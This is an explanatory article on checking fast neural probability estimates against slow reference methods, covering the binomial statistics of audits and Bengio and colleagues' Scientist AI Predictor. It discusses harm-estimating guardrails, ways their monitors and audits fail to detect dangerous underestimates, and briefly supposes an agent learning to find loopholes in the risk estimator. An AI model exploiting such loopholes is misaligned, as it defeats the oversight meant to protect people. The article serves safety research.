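# Random spot-checks of fast learned probability estimates against expensive reference computation

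## What is an amortized probability estimate, and what can it be checked against?

An amortized probability estimate is a probability that a neural network computes in a single pass, where a conventional method would run a long calculation for every question. Statisticians use such networks when the same kind of question comes up thousands of times, for instance when a laboratory wants to fit one model to tens of thousands of datasets. The network's answer doesn't show whether the conventional method would have produced the same number. One way to check is to redo a small random sample of the network's answers by the conventional method and count the mismatches.

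### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, 2016) includes a toy model small enough to work by hand. It has one unknown, x, which is true with probability 0.75 before any data come in (the prior) and otherwise false. An instrument gives readings that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on 2 if x is true and on 0 if x is false. The observed reading is 0.5.

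The likelihood measures how well each possibility accounts for that reading. The height of the bell curve at 0.5 is 0.130 if x is true and 0.352 if x is false. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.75 × 0.130 = 0.0971 and 0.25 × 0.352 = 0.0880. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1852, gives the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the unknown after the data. The posterior is 0.525 for true and 0.475 for false. The probability of "true" fell from 0.75 because the reading was closer to 0 than to 2.

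The paper gives 0.475 as the posterior probability that x is true, but that is the probability that x is false. Redoing the sum is a small spot-check that reveals the error within a minute.

In larger problems, the division is the hard step because the total covers every possibility. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, illustrate this with rain and wet grass. The probability that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over all the other weather that could have wetted it and over unmentioned facts, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unmentioned facts.

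### Amortized inference

Conventional methods work on that sum from scratch for each new observation, even when thousands of observations share one model. Ritchie and colleagues define amortized inference as using earlier inferences, or other work done in advance, to make later inferences faster. A network that does this is an amortized estimator. It is trained once, and each later query takes only a forward pass.

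*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training procedure. A computer draws values of the unknowns from the prior, simulates data from the likelihood given those values, and repeats this to build a large set of pairs. The network takes the data from each pair as input and outputs a distribution over the unknowns. A scoring rule measures how well that distribution predicts the drawn values, and training adjusts the network's weights to improve the average score.

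The scoring rule has to be strictly proper, which means that only the true posterior achieves the best expected score. The most common choice is the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true value. Suppose that for some reading the posterior probability of "true" is p and the network outputs q. The expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which has its only minimum at q = p. So the network can learn posterior probabilities without anyone computing them for training.

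In the toy model, the ideal posterior log-odds of "true" for a reading y are 2y − 0.90, where log-odds means the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A network with a single unit could represent this formula exactly, and would return probabilities of 0.525 at y = 0.5, 0.75 at y = 1 and 0.96 at y = 2. In realistic problems the target has no such formula, and the network only approximates the target.

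An estimator with a good average score can still be inaccurate on a given query. At y = 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.692 for the correct answer of 0.525 and 0.697 for an answer of 0.475, so an error of five percentage points barely changes it. Training then averages the penalty over all simulated readings, so unusual readings have little effect on the score. Li and colleagues warn that the same trained estimator may work well for some real datasets and be quite untrustworthy for others.

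### Three kinds of reference computation

A reference computation is the slow method whose answer serves as the standard for the fast one. The most direct kind is exact enumeration, which lists every possibility, multiplies prior by likelihood, and divides by the total, as in the hand calculation above. The result is exact apart from rounding, but the method becomes impractical as the number of unknowns grows. Twenty yes-or-no unknowns give about a million combinations, which a laptop handles easily. Sixty give about 10¹⁸, which would take 36 years for one query at a billion combinations per second.

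Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the full list with a random walk. The walk starts at some possibility, proposes a move to another, and compares prior times likelihood at the two. It always accepts a move to a higher value, and accepts a move to a lower one with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the current one. Because the walk uses only this ratio, the intractable total never has to be computed. In the toy model, the walk always accepts a proposed move from "false" to "true", and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.0880/0.0971 = 0.906. Over a long run it spends 1/1.906 of its time at "true", which is again 0.525. Li and colleagues call MCMC the gold standard of Bayesian computation for its theoretical guarantees and its diagnostics, though each new dataset requires a new run. Bengio and colleagues point out that MCMC can be very slow and inaccurate when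 the posterior has several separate peaks, or modes, because the walk may take extremely long to cross from one to another.

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and weights each draw to correct for the difference between the proposal and the posterior. The weight is prior times likelihood, divided by the probability with which the proposal produced the draw. With the misprinted 0.475 as the proposal's probability of "true", about 475 of 1,000 draws come up true, each with weight 0.0971/0.475 = 0.2045, and 525 come up false, each with weight 0.0880/0.525 = 0.1676. The weighted totals are 97.1 and 88.0, which gives "true" a share of 0.525 and corrects the error. The proposal can be the amortized estimator itself, as it is in one step of the workflow that Li and colleagues propose. This takes little compute, but it corrects only the possibilities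 that the proposal actually produces. If the estimator gives a possibility almost no probability, a run of ordinary length may contain no draws of it to reweight.

### The audit, step by step

With a fast estimator and a slow reference in hand, a random audit goes as follows.

1. Freeze the estimator. Further training produces a different function, and a count of errors that straddles the change describes neither version.
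2. Record every query together with the answer the estimator gave.
3. Draw queries at random from the record. Each draw leads to one random check, and the share of all answers that receive a check is the audit fraction. The draw comes after the answer, so that nothing about how the estimator handled a query can depend on whether a check will follow.
4. Recompute each drawn query by the reference method, with the same model and the same data.
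5. Compare the two answers against a tolerance that the auditor fixed beforehand. A gap larger than the tolerance is a deviation. With a tolerance of 0.03, an answer of 0.475 where the reference gives 0.525 counts as one.
6. Act on the count: keep relying on the estimator, add a safety margin to its answers, retrain it, or send more of the work to the slow method.

The count estimates the error rate, the share of queries on which the estimator deviates. This rate is defined only for a particular query distribution, meaning which queries arise and how often. The same estimator can have an error rate of 0.1% on last year's traffic and 20% on a new customer's queries.

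Amortization can save a lot of computing time, even with spot-checks. Suppose an MCMC run takes two minutes, training the network takes ten hours, and 10,000 datasets are waiting. Running MCMC on all of them would take about two weeks. The network needs almost no time beyond its ten hours of training, and an audit fraction of 1% adds 100 reference runs, or three hours and twenty minutes.

Practitioners more often check estimates that look suspicious than a random sample. The workflow of Li and colleagues flags a real dataset if it lies farther from the centre of the simulated training data than 95% of the training datasets do. Flagged datasets go on to importance sampling and, if that fails its own diagnostic, to MCMC. By default, the workflow accepts the fast answers for the rest without any reference computation. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of slow runs, but Li and colleagues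 caution that a dataset close to the training data does not necessarily get a better posterior. The workflow also gives no estimate of how often the accepted answers are wrong. Running the reference computation on a random sample of them would provide one.

### Two gaps

An audit compares the estimator with the model's posterior, but doesn't check whether that posterior matches the world. Suppose the instrument in the toy example is noisier than the model assumes, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The correct probability of "true" after a reading of 0.5 is then 0.70. An estimator that returns 0.525 still passes every check, because the reference computation also assumes a standard deviation of 1 and returns 0.525.

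The total error is at most the sum of the two gaps. More computation can close the gap between the estimator and the posterior, but only better data or a better model can close the gap between the posterior and the world. Checking that second gap requires outcomes, such as whether it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. An estimator can therefore pass an audit against the reference computation and still give badly wrong answers.

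### The Scientist AI Predictor and its guardrail

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues name both gaps in a 2025 AI safety paper. They propose Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. In their design, a world model proposes theories that explain the data, each with a prior probability that halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Nobody can compute that average in full, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate it.

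Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define the plan formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The network is the Predictor, Q. Its target is P_n, the posterior obtained by conditioning a prior on a dataset of n observations. P\* is the unknown true distribution. An audit measures the distance from Q to P_n, but not the distance from P_n to P\*. They acknowledge that P_n can be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad, and their theorems do not establish whether P_n captures the relevant hazards.

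The queries are statements in ordinary language. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, gives an example in its explainer *The Case for Scientist AI*, where the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Before training, a processing step sorts the raw text into facts and reports of claims. Measurements, outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a report that a particular person or source made a claim, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The training objective reaches its minimum only when Q equals P_n, and no part of it may reward a prediction for the effects of releasing it. The design is so far only a specification, and the 2026 paper supports it with definitions, proofs and informal arguments but no experiments.

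Q can return a probability directly from its network, or it can use a second learned component, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes sets of intermediate statements that bear on the question, Q assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several such sets. The second method is slower and should be more accurate, but it is a weak reference for checking the first because Q evaluates every statement the Explainer proposes, so an error in Q can pass into both answers. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. An audit against P_n would have to use a reference that does not depend on Q, or be limited to questions small enough to enumerate.

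A guardrail is a rule that uses these probabilities to block an action or an answer when the estimated probability of harm is too high. In the 2026 design, Q estimates the probability of a harm specified by the designers, once assuming the system releases its answer and once assuming it withholds the answer. If release raises the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, the system outputs "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure leads to harm, and the system withholds the answer.

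LawZero does not state the risk if the answer is not released. Suppose that risk is 1% and the threshold α is 0.5. An estimate of 30% raises the log-odds by 3.7, far above the threshold. If Q had returned 1.2% instead, the rise would have been 0.18, and the answer would have been released.

Bengio and colleagues use safety margins to allow for approximation error. Suppose that Q is within δ of P_n on all but a small share β of queries. A decision-maker who wants P_n to be below some limit can then require Q to be at least δ below that limit, and the reasoning fails only on that share β. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying the error from limited computation to future work. In auditing terms, δ is a tolerance and β is an error rate, so a random audit can estimate β directly, provided that a trustworthy reference exists.

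The same paper singles out overconfidence relative to the posterior P_n. For a chosen level ρ, Q fails whenever it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while P_n is more than ρ away from that same value. With ρ = 0.1, an estimated harm probability of 0.04 is a failure if the posterior probability is 0.12. The paper argues that such failures become rare as training goes on, but that after any finite amount of training there may still be uncommon queries on which Q is overconfident.

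In ordinary statistics, an analyst can usually catch an error of this sort before it does damage, by noticing an odd estimate, rerunning the model with MCMC and correcting the table. A guardrail acts on the estimate at once, and some of the actions it lets through cannot be undone. Underestimating harm is also worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate blocks a useful answer while an underestimate permits the harm. A query's stake is the loss that would follow from relying on a wrong answer to it, and a query is decision-relevant if its answer changes what the system or its users do. Most queries to a general-purpose predictor are neither decision-relevant nor high-stakes, but a simple random audit is equally likely to check any of them.

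In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post that predates the formal design, Bengio sorts the errors of an approximate posterior by how dangerous they are. Slightly wrong weights on the right theories are tolerable, since further training or a confidence interval can deal with them. A spurious theory that predicts harm makes the system too cautious. The dangerous error is missing a theory that predicts harm. Suppose one theory has posterior probability 0.9 and puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, while a second has probability 0.1 and puts it at 50%. The correct average is 5.1%. An estimator that has missed the second theory returns 0.1%, which is about fifty times too low, and nothing in its output indicates the error. Bengio notes that sampling from the network does not expose the omission, because the network hardly ever generates the theory it has missed.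 Importance sampling with the network as its proposal has the same weakness, so a check that relies on it could record a match where the estimator is most dangerously wrong.

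## How exact is the expensive answer, and when does a mismatch count as an error?

Exact enumeration is the only one of the three reference methods without error, but it is also the first to become computationally infeasible. Most audits therefore compare a fast approximation with a slow one. A mismatch could come from an error in either approximation, and both could be wrong even when they agree.

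### Why exact references run out

Computer scientists have studied this limit closely in Bayesian networks, which are models that give the probability of each unknown in terms of a few others that directly influence it, as rain and sprinklers influence whether grass is wet. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) summarizes the two central results. Cooper showed in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could therefore also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems, and most researchers believe no such method exists. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too.

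Even approximating a probability with guaranteed accuracy is hard, partly because a network can encode a logic puzzle so that some event has a probability above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. An approximation guaranteed to be within 10% of the correct value would have to be zero when there is no solution and above zero when there is one, so computing it would show whether the puzzle can be solved. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that the hardness holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. A model of rare accidents is likely to contain many such probabilities.

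These are worst-case results. As *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* points out, faster methods are still worth looking for, and many individual networks are easy. But the results make it very unlikely that any reference can guarantee an accurate answer to every query within a fixed time. An auditor who allows two hours per check should expect some checks to run out of time. Suppose 30 of 1,000 checks do, and 5 of the other 970 show a deviation. The share of deviations in the sample is then between 0.5% and 3.5%. Dropping the unfinished checks would give 0.5%, but that figure would cover only the queries that the reference could answer within two hours.

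*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post from the Princeton LIPS research group, notes that under reasonable assumptions some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute. For those distributions, an auditor can estimate an event's probability by drawing samples and counting how often the event occurs.

### How many samples a small probability needs

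Suppose an event has probability p and the reference draws m independent samples from the posterior. It estimates p by the fraction of samples in which the event occurs. Each sample contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p). The average of m samples has variance p(1 − p)/m, and its standard error is the square root of that. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

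√((1 − p)/(pm))

Estimating a probability p with a relative error of 10% takes m = 100(1 − p)/p samples. That is 100 samples at p = 0.5, about 100,000 at p = 0.001 and about 100 million at p = 0.000001. In both rare cases the event occurs about 100 times, and the precision depends almost entirely on that count. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. At one millisecond per sample, the check takes under two minutes at p = 0.001 and about 28 hours at p = 0.000001.

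A run that is much too short cannot return an estimate close to the correct value. With p = 0.000001 and 100,000 samples, about 90% of runs contain no event and return zero. The rest return at least 0.00001, which is ten times the correct value.

The auditor also can't calculate the required number of samples beforehand, because it depends on the unknown p. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) observes that the number is finite only if p is above zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide. An auditor can instead keep sampling until the event has occurred 100 times, and mark the check as unresolved if that takes too long.

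These figures assume independent samples. Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, so each gives less information than an independent sample would. If 20 draws give as much information as one independent sample, the reference computation needs 20 times as many draws.

### Convergence checks and what they miss

A Markov chain has to run long enough for its starting point to stop mattering. To check this, people usually run several chains from different starting points and compare them. Let W be the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chains' means. For long chains, the statistic R̂ ("R-hat") is approximately √((W + B)/W). If all the chains have explored the same distribution, B is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. A common rule is to accept values below 1.01.

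Suppose the posterior has two peaks, at 0 and 5, each with variance 1, and chains very rarely cross between them. If three chains stay at the first peak and one at the second, their means are 0, 0, 0 and 5, so B is 6.25 and R̂ is 2.7, a clear failure. If all four stay at the first peak, R̂ is about 1 and the run passes. R̂ compares the chains only with each other, so it can't detect a peak that none of them has visited.

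In the earlier example, an estimator missed a theory that predicts harm and returned 0.1% instead of 5.1%. Four chains that start near the more probable theory and never leave it also return 0.1%. They pass the convergence check, and the audit records a match.

The chains' starting points can make this more likely. The workflow of Li and colleagues starts the chains from the amortized estimator's own draws, which helps them converge sooner. That is reasonable for producing posteriors quickly, but in an audit it can make the reference miss the same theories the estimator missed. Starting from the prior is safer. If the prior gives the missing theory a probability of 10%, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 chains starts there. If the chains still don't cross between theories, R̂ is large, and the auditor at least learns that the reference has failed.

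Importance sampling has a similar check with a similar blind spot. Li and colleagues fit a curve to the largest weights to estimate how heavy their tail is, which they call k̂. With more than 2,000 draws, they accept the result if k̂ is at most 0.7. Above that, a few very large weights dominate the average, and the number of draws needed soon becomes impractical. But if the estimator gives the missing theory a probability of 1 in 100,000, 98% of runs with 2,000 draws never produce it, and k̂ can still be low enough to pass.

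Passing a convergence check also doesn't mean that every probability from the run is accurate. A chain can estimate the average of each unknown very well and still never sample a one-in-a-million event.

### Choosing the error measure

Even with a trustworthy reference, the auditor has to decide which gaps count as deviations. The three usual measures are the absolute gap, the relative gap (here, the gap divided by the reference answer) and the gap in log-odds, and they rank the same errors differently.

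| Estimator | Reference | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 98% | 3.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.05 | 5% | 3.98 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99% | 4.61 |

An absolute tolerance can't separate a harmless error near 50% from a fifty-fold underestimate of harm. A relative tolerance can, but the result depends on whether the auditor asks about harm or safety. If the two answers are 0.001 and 0.051 as probabilities of harm, they are 0.999 and 0.949 as probabilities of safety, and the relative gap falls from 98% to 5%. The log-odds gap is 3.98 either way. Log-odds also suit the guardrail in the 2026 Predictor design, which acts when the log-odds of harm rise. But they exaggerate differences between negligible probabilities. The largest log-odds gap in the table is between one in a million and one in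 ten thousand, a difference that may not matter.

For a guardrail, the most useful test is whether its decision changes when the auditor replaces the estimator's answer with the reference answer. If the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, it allows the action at an estimate of 0.001 but blocks it at a reference answer of 0.051. If the estimate is one in a million and the reference answer is one in ten thousand, the guardrail allows the action either way because both are below the threshold.

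Near the threshold, this test can count a small mismatch as an error. An estimate of 0.9% against a reference answer of 1.1% reverses the decision, although relying on the estimate adds very little risk. The auditor should therefore record both numbers, and count actions wrongly allowed separately from actions wrongly blocked. With both numbers recorded, the auditor can also rescore old checks if the threshold changes.

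A guardrail that uses a difference in log-odds needs two reference computations per check, one assuming the system releases its answer and one assuming it doesn't. The standard error of a log-odds estimated from m samples is roughly 1/√(mp(1 − p)), where p is the probability being estimated. If both risks are near 1% and the threshold is 0.5, reducing the standard error of the difference to a tenth of the threshold, or 0.05, takes about 81,000 samples for each computation.

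### Correcting for a noisy reference

The tolerance has to be wide compared with the reference's own error. In the toy model from the previous section, the posterior probability was 0.525 and the tolerance was 0.03. A reference that draws 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.016, so even a perfect estimator would differ from it by more than the tolerance about 6% of the time. With 10,000 samples, this would almost never happen.

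Noise causes both false alarms and misses near a guardrail's threshold. Suppose a guardrail should allow only actions with at most a 1% chance of harm, and an auditor checks 10,000 actions it allowed. The posterior probability of harm is 0.6% for 9,900 of them, and 1.5% for the other 100, which the guardrail should have blocked. The reference draws 1,000 samples for each action and reports a mismatch if harm occurs in more than 10 of them.

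When the true probability of a harmful sample is 0.6%, reference runs average 6 harmful samples, but 4.2% of runs contain more than 10, which produces about 417 false alarms. When the true probability is 1.5%, runs average 15 harmful samples, but 11.7% contain 10 or fewer, so the audit catches only 88 of the 100 real errors. In total, the audit reports 505 mismatches, an error rate of 5.05%, when the correct rate is 1%.

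If the auditor knows how often the reference makes each mistake, the correction is simple. Let r be the observed mismatch rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the share of real errors that the reference catches. If the true error rate is e, then r = es + (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives:

e = (r − f)/(s − f)

Here the corrected rate is (5.05 − 4.2)/(88.3 − 4.2), or 1.0%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

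The correction fixes the average but does not restore the lost precision. With 10,000 checks, the 95% range for the corrected rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.5%, compared with 0.8% to 1.2% for a reference without noise. The correction is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If the auditor believed f was 4.5%, the corrected error rate would be about 0.7%.

It is usually better to rerun the mismatches with more samples. Using 100,000 samples for each of the 505 would remove practically every false alarm and leave the 88 real errors. Dividing their share of all checks by 0.883, to allow for real errors the first round missed, again gives an error rate of 1.0%. The two rounds together use about 60 million samples, while running every check with 100,000 would use a billion.

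In a real audit the posterior probabilities vary from query to query, so f and s have to be estimated another way. One way is to use small problems with exact answers. Another is to run the reference twice on the same queries with different random numbers, which shows how much its answers scatter. Repeated runs don't reveal an error that every run shares, such as when all the chains miss the same peak. For queries with that problem, s may be close to zero, and the formula can't recover errors that the reference never detects.

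### An experiment with an exact posterior

These difficulties disappear in a world small enough to enumerate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; revised version published 2025) compares guardrails in such a world. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten random bits, and the machine has a hidden list of ten more. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each payout is that average plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms tend to be the most dangerous.

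There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the program can update the exact posterior probability of every one after each pull. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which forbids an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold C:

- A "cheating" guardrail uses the real hidden list, which the agent doesn't know.
- The posterior guardrail averages the chance of an explosion over all 1,024 lists, weighted by their posterior probabilities.
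- A cautious guardrail takes the list with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of an explosion, and uses the chance that this list predicts.
- Another cautious guardrail uses the worst prediction among all plausible lists. A list is plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every more probable list.

Over 10,000 episodes, the posterior guardrail allowed no explosions at low values of C, but many at higher ones. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail. The posterior guardrail used an exact posterior, so an audit against that posterior would have found no errors. Even the cheating guardrail often failed to prevent an explosion at C = 0.1, since a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one.

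The plausible-list guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near 0. When α was near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. The theory guarantees that the guardrail's estimate is at least the true risk in a share 1 − 1,024α of cases, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. In practice, the estimate was high enough much more often than that for larger α, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually gave an underestimate.

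Bengio and colleagues warn that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. A small error can change which theories are in the set, as in the earlier example of two theories with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With α = 0.05, both are plausible, so the guardrail uses the second theory's 50% chance of harm. If an estimator gives that theory a probability of 0.04 instead, it drops out of the set and the guardrail uses the first theory's 0.1%. The average over both theories changes much less, from 5.1% to 2.1%. An audit of a cautious guardrail therefore has to check the number the guardrail uses, because a tolerance on the average could let this error pass.

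The experiment used no neural network, so it shows how guardrails behave with a perfect posterior but not with an amortized estimator. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio presents guardrails as an alternative to current safety tests, which he describes as spot checks that try to judge an AI from special cases. A guardrail would instead assess each action. He lists the errors of a learned predictor as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator, so the estimator now needs checking instead of the agent.

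### What can serve as a reference for claims in ordinary language?

Nobody can enumerate the possibilities behind a claim such as "these steps would yield at least five grams of toxin". MCMC and importance sampling don't solve the problem either, because both need a program that computes prior times likelihood. For the Scientist AI Predictor, that program would have to calculate how probable its whole dataset is under any given causal model of the world. There is no practical way to compute the correct posterior probability, but Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that "the posterior probability of this claim is below 1%" is still a definite mathematical statement, even if the claim is about someone's private intentions.

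Some partial references exist. An auditor could describe the exploding slot machine in sentences, ask the network for the chance that the next pull causes an explosion, and compare its answer with the exact posterior. This would test whether the network can update on evidence, though good results may not carry over to questions about toxins. If a claim can be settled by running a program or proving a theorem, the reference answer is 0 or 1. But people mostly want probabilities for claims that they can't settle this way.

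Consistency tests cover more cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether they respect contradictions and entailments. For example, the probability that the steps yield ten grams can't be higher than the probability that they yield five. A failure proves that at least one answer is wrong, but an estimator can pass and still be wrong. It could give a 0.1% chance of harm and a 99.9% chance of no harm in every paraphrase when the posterior probability of harm is 5.1%.

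A reference produced by letting the same network think for longer can repeat the network's errors. Longer thinking can improve an answer, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess. But in their design the network also judges each step of the reasoning. Suppose it has wrongly given the second theory a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, and the Explainer correctly proposes that theory as relevant. The longer calculation is then 0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 50%, which is about 0.15%, whereas the correct probability would have given 5.1%. Because 0.15% is close to the direct answer of 0.1%, the audit records a match even though the reasoning considered the right theory.

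Bengio and colleagues respond to a related worry by saying that training penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions. This should make it harder for the network to reach a bad conclusion through steps that don't fit together. It gives less protection in the example above, where the steps fit together but one of the probabilities used in them is wrong.

An audit can miss a large share of the errors in the direct answers if the longer reasoning makes the same errors. Suppose each method is wrong on 2% of queries. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.04% of queries, and the audit would catch nearly every error in the direct answers. If the longer reasoning repeats 60% of those errors, the audit catches errors on only 0.8% of queries. It also flags mismatches on another 0.8% where the direct answer was right. The correction for a noisy reference would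 work here if the auditor knew the 60% figure, but measuring it requires correct answers from a source other than the network.

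## How many random checks does it take to bound the error rate?

Suppose an auditor has a trustworthy reference and has decided what counts as an error. Each random check then either finds an error or doesn't. If the estimator is wrong on a share e of all queries and the auditor picks queries independently, the number of errors found follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated flips of a biased coin. The auditor can therefore calculate in advance how many checks are needed to support a given claim about the error rate.

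### When every check is clean

If the error rate is e, n random checks all come back clean with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 100 checks all come back clean 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the error rate is lower. At the same error rate, 299 checks all come back clean less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who sees 299 clean checks can rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

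In general, let δ be the chance the auditor will accept of passing an estimator with error rate e. The auditor needs (1 − e)ⁿ to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e)

For a small error rate e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so it takes about 3/e clean checks to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below e. So n clean checks put an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

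| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks, 95% confidence | Clean checks, 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at two minutes per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 58 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 days |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 11 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more checks, while lowering the bound on the error rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. In the Scientist AI design, the safety margin works on all but a fraction β of queries. Showing with 95% confidence that β is below one in a million would take about three million reference computations without a single mismatch.

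The formula doesn't depend on how many answers the estimator gives. Auditing 1% of 10,000 answers takes 100 checks, which can rule out an error rate of 3%. Auditing 1% of a million answers takes 10,000 checks, which can rule out an error rate of 0.03%.

The 95% is how often the audit catches bad estimators, not the probability that an estimator that passes is good. That probability also depends on how common bad estimators were before the audit. Suppose half the estimators that reach an audit have an error rate of exactly 1% and the rest make no errors. Among those that pass 299 checks, about 5% are bad. If 99% were bad before the audit instead of half, 83% of those that pass are bad.

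An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using 95% upper bounds in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. Suppose one estimator has passed 299 checks without an error and another has made 60 errors in 10,000 checks. Their 95% upper bounds are 1.0% and 0.74%, so someone comparing bounds would pick the second. But the second almost certainly has an error rate near 0.6%, while the first has an expected error rate of 0.33% if every rate was equally plausible before the checks. The paper recommends putting all available information into the prior and using the full posterior.

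### When some checks fail

Most long audits find some errors. The standard tool is then the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets out in its one-sided form. After k errors in n checks, the upper bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have had probability δ. It is the value p that solves:

P(0 errors) + P(1 error) + … + P(k errors) = δ

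Here P(i errors) is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, as before. For other values of k it has no simple solution, but most statistical software can compute p as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

| Errors in 1,000 checks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
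| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

Software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between the upper and lower bounds. After 1,000 clean checks, the interval's upper bound is 0.37%. An auditor who only needs to exclude high error rates should ask for the one-sided bound.

The interval in most introductory textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless here. If the checks find no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval puts the error rate at exactly zero, even after ten checks. The Clopper–Pearson interval tends to be too wide instead. Because the number of errors is always a whole number, the interval can't contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time, so it does so at least 95% of the time and often more. Thulin calculates that this makes the two-sided interval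 wider than the best-known approximate ones by about 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points at 1,000 checks. That difference is noticeable when the error rate is a fraction of a percent, but the approximate intervals can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time at some error rates. Thulin notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals such as Clopper–Pearson for this reason.

A rule that allows no errors can also reject good estimators. An estimator with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still fails a 299-check audit 26% of the time. The auditor can reduce this risk by allowing one error in 473 checks, two in 628 or five in 1,049. Passing any of these audits also rules out an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence. The same estimator fails the 473-check audit 8% of the time and the 628-check audit 3% of the time. The auditor has to choose one plan before the first check.

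### Checking a finite batch

The coin model assumes an endless supply of queries. Often the auditor has a fixed batch instead, such as the 10,000 datasets in the earlier example, and wants to know how many of those answers are wrong. Nobody needs to check the same answer twice, so each clean check leaves any bad answers slightly more concentrated among the rest. If B of the N answers are bad, the chance that n checks find none of them is:

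C(N − B, n) / C(N, n)

| Answers in the batch | Bad answers, at 1% | Clean checks to rule that out, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 500 | 5 | 225 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

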